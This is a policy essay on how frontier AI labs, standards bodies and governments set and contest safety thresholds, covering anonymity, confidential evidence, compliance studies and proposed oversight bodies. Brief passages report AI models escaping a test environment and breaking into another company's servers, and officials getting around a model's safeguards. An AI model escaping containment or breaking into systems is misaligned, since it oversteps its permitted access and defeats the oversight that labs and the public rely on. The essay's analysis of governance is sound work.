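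The committee could guess what the silent labs think. If it assumed both would have said 2.5, it would get 4.8 again. But they may have been silent because they were waiting for someone else to object or had never run the test, in which case the correction would introduce a new error.

Nobody has shown that this has happened to a real AI threshold. Showing it would require the labs' private estimates, and the labs haven't yet had a common numerical threshold to disagree about.

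### Delay

A lab that doesn't want to give in can keep arguing. Delay does it little harm if it already has its own policy, and it may welcome a few more months without a common rule.

The best-known study of such delays is Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). It examined the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards by consensus. The group's work slowed down between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. More complicated technology could explain some of the slowdown, so Simcoe compared proposed standards with documents that the group published only for information, which companies had less reason to fight over. He linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would profit from a standard.

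AI labs have similar conflicts, because a threshold can determine whose model needs expensive safeguards. But there are only a few frontier labs, and several already cooperate through the Forum, so they may settle their differences faster than hundreds of internet companies could.

Waiting for a better threshold is worthwhile only if it arrives soon enough. Suppose a rough threshold would prevent 7 units of harm a month and a better one 10, and that new models will make both obsolete in two years. The rough threshold would prevent 24 × 7 = 168 units if it took effect today. The better one would prevent (24 − d) × 10 if it arrived after d months. These totals are equal when d is 7.2, so waiting more than about seven months for the better threshold would prevent less harm overall. The Forum's members took longer than that to restate that "significant" has no definition.

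A committee could also adopt the rough threshold now and improve it later. This works only if the labs that like the rough version don't block the revision.

### Choosing a friendly standards body

Companies that dislike one body's rules can often go to another. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole model a technology owner who needs an endorsement to convince users. A strict body's endorsement is more convincing, but the body may refuse or demand concessions. The owner therefore picks the friendliest body that users will still believe.

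Suppose customers buy from a lab only if their trust in it is at least 70 out of 100. A friendly auditor's approval adds 10 points, and a strict auditor's adds 30. A lab that starts at 65 needs only the friendly auditor, while a lab that starts at 45 needs the strict one. The labs with the best reputations may therefore face the weakest checks, though they may also need less checking. If customers can't tell the auditors apart, every lab will choose the friendly one.

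Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2007) found some support for this in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations*. Standards bodies that favoured the companies offering a technology required fewer concessions from them. The White House accord gives its signatories a similar choice, since each hires its own auditor.

Labs and other companies can also choose which body to report incidents to. On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Companies would confidentially report security incidents, near misses and misbehaviour by AI agents. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn those affected and base recommendations on recurring failures.

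SAFE sets no capability thresholds, so it doesn't compete directly with the labs' frameworks. It overlaps with the Forum's information-sharing agreement, but only the Forum's six members take part in that. The alliance, by contrast, had more than 120 members a week after its launch, including banks and security companies, and took public comments on its draft.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when SiliconANGLE reported on it. The alliance had formed days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, and Anthropic soon reported break-ins of its own. So two of the labs with the most relevant experience were outside the group writing the rules, much like the two silent labs in the example. Unlike those labs, they had published accounts of what happened, which the drafters could use.

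Two bodies can try different methods, and a company that distrusts one might report to the other. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum and have given software to the alliance, so they could share what they learn from each with the other. But patterns are harder to spot if reports are split between the two bodies, and a company with an embarrassing incident could choose whichever asks fewer questions.

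### A change in the EU code

One provision in the EU's code of practice was weakened during drafting and then partly restored. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The third, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested to the Commission that this made protecting fundamental rights voluntary.

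The final code requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination isn't on that list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The final version is therefore stricter than the third draft but less specific than the first.

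The companies may have brought about the first change and the politicians the second, but the chairs may have had their own reasons. They may have thought, for instance, that the code should focus on dangers that come mainly from the most capable models.

### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

A well-written standard achieves nothing if its signatories ignore it. The most detailed check of compliance covers the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and answered them for 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

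The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple, which had joined last, did worst with 13 percent. Companies scored particularly badly on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might have good reasons not to describe its security in public. High scores can mislead too. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 percent, but half of them got full marks because they didn't make models that generate images or sound.

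The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored an average of 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. This gap doesn't establish that membership makes companies keep their promises, because the members are also among the largest and best-known developers, and all of them were in the first group to sign. They may have scored well because the commitments described what they were already doing.

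In the same study, two researchers scored every company separately before comparing notes, and they agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 answers. That is about halfway between perfect agreement and the 50 percent expected if each had said yes at random about half the time. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as one of the main causes of the disagreement. Two auditors checking the same lab against a vague threshold would probably disagree for the same reason.

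Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the U.S. AI Safety Institute test their models. Officials drafting a threshold at the time may therefore have had much better evidence about these two labs than about the others.

Some companies don't report at all. When the Brennan Center assessed companies' promises about deceptive AI content, 65.5 percent of the cases it marked as unmet or lacking information came from companies that had filed no report.

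### Judging the frameworks themselves

Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed what the companies promise, not whether they follow through. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

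No company scored as high as 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, because most relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the frameworks typically lack numerical limits on risk, and that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow the frameworks.

The scores depend heavily on the researchers' choices. They wrote the criteria as a goal, so low scores were to be expected in a young industry. They gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20, partly because it covered more than the frameworks. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

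The researchers count six companies that promised a framework in Seoul but never published one, while METR's list implies eight. The difference is probably IBM and Samsung, which published documents that METR calls similar but doesn't include in its list of twelve.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The chemical industry has regulated itself for longer. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental practices that all its members had to adopt. For years, the programme had no outside checks and no real penalties.

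*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The paper concluded that such programmes struggle to work without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the reputation of membership while leaving the effort to others.

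This is a warning for voluntary AI standards, but the comparison isn't exact. Chemical companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could measure what members actually did. AI has no comparable measure of danger. A shared AI standard could fail in the same way, and outsiders might take much longer to notice.

### When taking part improves a standard

Labs can also improve standards, because they often know first when a test has stopped working. In its February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum listed SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, among the tests its members used as evidence about cyber risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all cited the test.

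Ten days later, OpenAI published an audit of the test that examined 138 problems models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems, were flawed because they rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Some models had also seen problems from the test during training. A threshold based on this test could have missed a capable model whose correct answers were marked wrong, or caught a weaker one that had memorised the answers.

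OpenAI's objection was about as useful as an objection can be, because OpenAI had helped create the test and gave evidence that others could check. OpenAI also risked relatively little by objecting, since the problems were already public and the audit didn't reveal when it would release its next model. The objection is therefore weaker evidence that labs would be as open about a test whose results they want to keep secret.

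A loose standard can also reduce total risk more than a strict one if more labs follow it. Suppose each of five labs creates 100 units of risk. If a strict standard cuts a lab's risk by 60 percent but only two labs accept it, it removes 120 units. If a loose standard cuts a lab's risk by 30 percent and all five accept it, it removes 150.

The result depends on which labs join. If the two careful labs have the strongest models and account for 350 of the 500 units, the strict standard would remove 210 units and the modest one would still remove 150. But if criminals can switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, a strict standard at two labs might achieve almost nothing.

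Anterola and colleagues would combine the two approaches by setting a minimum that every lab must meet and letting any lab go further. They think a shared minimum would reduce the pressure on careful labs to copy careless ones. The danger is that labs treat the minimum as all that anyone can ask of them, and those that used to do more stop.

The minimum standard wouldn't have to be very low. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best provision any company had adopted on each point would score 54 percent, three times the median. At least one company has accepted each of those provisions, which makes it harder for the others to call them impossible. But no company has accepted them all, and a provision may be harder for rivals to carry out than for the lab that wrote it.

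## Rules and institutions that make objecting less costly

A lab with evidence against a draft threshold will share it only if it expects to gain more than it loses (Δp × b > c in the earlier formula). Drafters can't do much about b, how much the lab would benefit from a better text. But they can lower c, what the lab loses by objecting, by hiding who objected or what the evidence was. They can also raise Δp, the effect of an objection on the text, by promising to answer each objection.

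### Anonymous objections

A secretariat with no ties to any lab could collect objections, remove the names and pass the text to the drafters. Unlike a trade association, it would keep the objector's name from competitors as well as the public.

In the earlier example, Lab B put the chance that Lab A was near a threshold at 0.30. It would raise this to 0.68 if A objected by name and lower it to 0.19 if A stayed silent. Now let five similar labs comment through the secretariat, which reports exactly one objection. B doesn't know who made it, so it gives each lab a one in five chance of being the objector. Its estimate for any given lab is:

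(0.68 + 4 × 0.19) / 5 ≈ 0.29

That is only slightly lower than what B believed before the consultation, because B expected an average of 1.1 objections from five labs and heard one.

If B is one of the five labs and did not object, only four labs could have objected, and B would put the probability that each one did at about 0.31. If the consultation had only two labs, B would know that the other one had objected.

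Removing the names also doesn't hide how many labs objected:

| Objections from five labs | B's estimate for any one lab |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.68 |

If all five labs object, anonymity doesn't hide who objected. The secretariat could pass on each point only once, however many labs made it, but the drafters would then not know whether a problem worried one lab or all of them.

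Anonymity would also make labs less likely to wait for one another to object. In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, the chance that all five labs stayed silent was 60 percent when objecting reduced a lab's payoff by 2. If anonymity cut that loss to 0.5, the chance would fall to about 11 percent. Some chance would remain because even an anonymous objection takes work that each lab would rather leave to another.

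Anonymity also helps a lab that just wants a looser rule, since nobody can compare its objection with what it does later. The secretariat could publish the names after, say, two years, when the models in question are probably obsolete. A lab that objected dishonestly would then have to expect questions about it. Some honest labs might still stay silent, because even a two-year-old objection can be used against them in a lawsuit.

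### How technical detail identifies the author

The estimate of 0.29 assumes that the objection contains no clues about who wrote it, but the most useful objections are full of clues. If the text mentions a laboratory trial with novices, and B knows that only two of the five labs have run one, B's estimate for each of those two rises to about 0.44. More generally, if B thinks there is a probability w that A wrote the only objection, its estimate for A is:

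w × 0.68 + (1 − w) × 0.19

Details in a comment can also prove that its author is near the threshold. In the hypothetical comment that the lawyers edited, the lab's next model scored 71 on a test with a threshold of 60. A lab that writes this has a model above the threshold, so 1 replaces 0.68 in the formula.

| Probability that A is the author | B's estimate for A after a general objection | B's estimate for A after an objection that reports a score above the threshold |
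|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

B may also recognise a lab by its vocabulary, its way of running a test, or an argument one of its scientists made at a workshop. The secretariat could rewrite the text and replace "71" with "well above the threshold", but the drafters would then lose the same information as they did when the lawyers rewrote it.

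### Confidential evidence

A lab could instead give its evidence to a government tester or an auditor, who tells the drafters only the conclusion. The tester might report that at least one unreleased model scores above the threshold without giving novices much practical help. That would give the drafters a good reason to change the test without revealing whose model it was.

Rivals would learn little from such a report if the tester had examined models from all five labs. Assuming that B treats the labs as independent, its estimate for each lab would rise from 0.30 to:

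0.30 / (1 − 0.7⁵) ≈ 0.36

Here 0.7⁵ is the probability that none of the five has a model above the threshold. But if everyone knows the tester has examined only one lab's models, the report identifies that lab.

The drafters would have to trust a conclusion they couldn't check, so the tester needs to be competent and reasonably stable. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Britain's AI Security Institute could do the same work, but until 11 October the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving it early access to their models (CNA, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*).

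A lab also has to consider what else officials might do with its evidence. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that officials had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5, days after its release. By 1 July access had been restored and Anthropic had promised to let the government review its frontier models before release, Fortune (2026) reported. Although the dispute did not involve an objection to a standard, another lab might now hesitate to give officials evidence that its next model can do something dangerous.

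A limited-use rule would make objecting easier by barring officials from using evidence they received for drafting a standard to punish the lab. In November 2026, Australia announced plans for mandatory safety rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement didn't mention such a protection for incident reports. However, a government review released the same day recommended exploring ways to protect those who report incidents.

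It is hard to decide how far the protection should go. Officials can't be expected to ignore evidence that a model could help someone start an epidemic next month. But an exception for urgent dangers gives labs a reason to withhold the most worrying results, which the drafters need most.

### A duty to comment

A standards body could require every lab to name the weakest part of a draft test and give reasons. Labs near the threshold and labs far from it would then object equally often, so the fact that a lab had objected would not indicate how close it was to the threshold, and B's estimate would stay at 0.30. The requirement would also keep labs from leaving this work to others.

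A lab's writing could still reveal its identity. For example, a lab that is about to cross a biology threshold may write ten pages about biology while the others write a paragraph. The body could reduce this risk by giving every lab the same questions and length limit, and by asking about the test instead of the labs' own models. It could ask, for instance, whether a high score would show that a novice could complete the task.

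Labs could respond with filler. The body could reject comments that lack technical reasons, much as ISO and IEC don't count negative votes that lack them, but it couldn't tell whether a lab had left out its best evidence. A lab could also leave a voluntary body if it disliked the duty to respond.

### Fixing thresholds before any lab is near them

An objection reveals much less when nobody expects the objector to be near the threshold. If B's starting estimate were 0.02 instead of 0.30, and labs behaved as in the original example, a named objection would raise it only to:

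(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09

The labs would also find it easier to be honest about where the threshold belongs, because they wouldn't yet know whose model it would affect first.

However, a threshold set early rests on little evidence. The drafters may pick a test that turns out not to measure real danger, or one that models pass a year sooner than anyone expected. They also can't easily know whether it is still early, because the only evidence that it isn't may be a strong model that one lab hasn't released.

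One compromise is for labs to agree early on the level of harm that requires safeguards, but leave the test for measuring it open to revision. For example, they could agree now that safeguards are required when a model enables 10 more novices in 100 to complete a dangerous task than could do so with the tools available in a set year. They would still argue later about how to measure this, and a lab near the threshold would have a reason to prefer a forgiving test. But that lab would find it harder to argue that 10 more novices in 100 are too few to matter.

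### Published answers

Drafters could also publish a short summary of each objection, with their answer and reasons. If this made drafters take objections more seriously, labs would have more reason to object. In the earlier example, a lab expected to gain 0.3 × 10 = 3 from objecting but lose 4, so it stayed silent. If a duty to answer raised the chance of a fix from 0.3 to 0.45, the lab would expect to gain 4.5 and would object even under its own name.

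The American rules described earlier already require written answers to objections for ordinary technical standards, so requiring them is practical. Drafters can still avoid the point in their answers, and companies that want delay can send hundreds of small objections. The summaries must also omit details that would identify an anonymous lab.

When labs object anonymously, readers can't judge their motives. Publishing the drafters' answers to objections partly makes up for this, because readers can still see whether the drafters gave a good reason for changing the text.

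### The bodies that labs have proposed

In June and July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Demis Hassabis each proposed a way of overseeing frontier AI in the United States. The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, backed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, became public in September. The proposals say a lot about testing and very little about how to disagree with a test:

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Who sees capability data | How it handles objections | Who has no vote |
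|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the industry | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives, under federal oversight | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories for security tests | No procedure described | Not settled |
| Google's regulatory organisation | The industry | Independent directors and industry representatives; a federal agency can veto | The organisation and auditors; the government gets some models early | Companies can respond to audit findings; no procedure for objecting to a standard | Companies without a frontier model can't be members |
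| Anthropic's agency | Presumably taxpayers | Officials | The agency; labs also publish findings | Probably the usual duty to answer significant comments on binding rules | All companies |
| OpenAI's stronger CAISI | Presumably taxpayers | Officials, who can only recommend | CAISI | Probably no duty to answer comments on recommendations | All companies |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Presumably the founders or members | Undecided | Undecided | No procedure reported | Undecided, but Meta and many open-source developers are unlikely to face the first evaluations |

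Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. The essay proposed that labs voluntarily submit models to the new body for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown, though the labs would probably need a statute to protect them from antitrust suits. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

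Under Hassabis's plan, the labs would help design the first tests, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that labs couldn't train their models to pass them. Secrecy is a good way to get accurate scores, but it would prevent a lab from objecting to a question until after its model had failed. By then the body would know whose model was at stake and might suspect the lab of objecting out of self-interest.

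Hassabis hoped to have the body working by the end of 2026 and said other lab leaders broadly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*), but that plan later stalled.

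In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had suggested a similar body, a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), whose members would be developers of frontier models. Under Google's proposal, these models would at first be identified partly by the computing power used to train them, even though Google considers this a poor measure of risk, and later by a measure of capability. The FARO could pay market salaries, which would help it hire people who can tell a good objection from a bad one.

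Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on test results. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the proposed agency to the Federal Aviation Administration and reports that Amodei wants it to be able to block releases from its first day.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), also from June, would make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, according to *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*. Tech Jack Solutions reports that CAISI could recommend safeguards but explicitly couldn't approve or block a release. This account is more definite than the comparison of company policies cited earlier, which found no OpenAI position on blocking.

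A lab risks less by showing its results to OpenAI's version of CAISI than to Anthropic's agency, because CAISI couldn't hold up the lab's next product. The lab may therefore be more open about a test's weaknesses. But if CAISI found a real danger, it could only ask the lab to fix it. The power to block a dangerous model would probably improve overall safety more than some extra openness, especially if the law requires labs to hand over their results anyway.

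### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

According to 李, the Authority would have no government oversight and would support outside testing before release, set incident-reporting rules, work out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself. Some doubted that CAISI had enough resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work.

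The planners were also discussing possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Trump on AI. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano were candidates for scientific adviser. They might bring some independence, although Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The planners hadn't yet approached everyone they were considering.

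Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. A news aggregator has since reported a formal launch, but none of the three companies seems to have announced one, so it is safer to treat the Authority as still planned.

### What FINRA and INPO can teach

Hassabis and the Authority's planners both took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, licenses them and resolves disputes. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

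The SEC's oversight is the part of this arrangement that helps objectors most. FINRA has to file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The Authority's founders currently plan to copy FINRA without an equivalent of the SEC, so a lab that lost an argument might have nobody to appeal to.

FINRA also has roughly 3,000 member firms, while there are only a few frontier labs. Competitors learn practically nothing about any one firm from an anonymous objection that any of the 3,000 could have made. FINRA's rules are mostly about well-understood conduct, like how brokers treat their customers, so a firm can usually criticise a rule without hinting at a secret product. A firm that FINRA expels generally can't keep selling securities to the public, but a lab that left the Authority could still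 sell AI.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is in some ways a closer precedent. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect and grade nuclear plants. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how chief executives saw one another's grades at a private meeting. A bad grade could embarrass an executive in front of his peers and raise his company's insurance costs.

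Rees's title refers to the utilities' fear that an accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them. The labs are in a similar position, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter rules for everyone, so they have a reason to listen when a rival says a safety test doesn't work.

But utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so one utility could admit a problem without losing customers to another. The labs compete directly, so a private meeting where executives compared test scores would give competitors the information whose disclosure discourages labs from objecting. They could compare grades for their safeguards instead, though even these might reveal something about a lab's model if the lab needs the strictest safeguards only after the model crosses a threshold.

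Government regulation also strengthened peer pressure. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. Federal regulators shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty, and INPO's criticism then helped to force out the utility's leaders. Without a regulator that can order shutdowns, an AI version of INPO might be easier to ignore.

### Embedded evaluators and auditors

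Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. An embedded evaluator sees test results as they arrive, so the lab doesn't have to decide when to share them. If the evaluators at every lab reported to the drafters on the same day each quarter, the timing of a report would reveal nothing about a coming release.

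This works only if the evaluator can speak to the drafters without the lab's permission. An evaluator who needs approval for each report, or hopes the lab will renew the contract, may report as cautiously as the lab's lawyers would. An organisation with evaluators in several labs could combine its findings, but it would know several companies' secrets, and a rival could try to hire its staff.

Google would usually give auditors only standard sets of documents, such as model cards (published descriptions of a model and its tests), partly to protect its intellectual property. Companies could also correct problems before an audit report became final, and FARO would receive the reports in confidence. These documents may be enough for an auditor to check whether a lab followed its own safety framework, but the auditor is unlikely to discover from them that a threshold in the framework is in the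 wrong place. Google does want more thorough audits once good technical standards exist.

Musk has suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a strong incentive to do so. But testing would also give them a close look at an unreleased product, and a lab that worries about what an objection reveals would have much more reason to worry about that access.

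### Do the largest labs still write the rules?

None of these remedies addresses Cohere's complaint that a few dominant companies would write the rules. Anonymity could make the problem worse, because outsiders wouldn't know which large lab had got a standard changed.

李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers will struggle to take part in writing its standards. Smaller developers would at first avoid the cost of its evaluations, but if their models later crossed the threshold, they would have to follow rules that their competitors had written. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the broader criticism that, through its plan, Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem at all.

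The labs have most of the evidence, and a body without them would set worse thresholds. That is a reason to hear from them, but it doesn't justify giving them a vote. In the EU, companies advised on the code of practice while independent experts wrote it. An American body could likewise take confidential evidence from the labs, leave the vote to people who don't work for them, and publish an answer to every objection.

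The voters would need enough expertise to challenge what the labs told them, and the industry would probably fund that expertise. A fee fixed by law would give the labs less influence than contributions they could withdraw after losing a vote. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework, so that a private body couldn't set lower ones. About 400 scientists went further in October and called for an international body to oversee containment standards for advanced AI with cyber capabilities, because they didn't think voluntary commitments were enough, CNA reported.

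These proposals would limit the largest labs' control, but they depend on governments using their power predictably. ARI complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A lab that doesn't know what officials will hold against it has good reason to say nothing to them.
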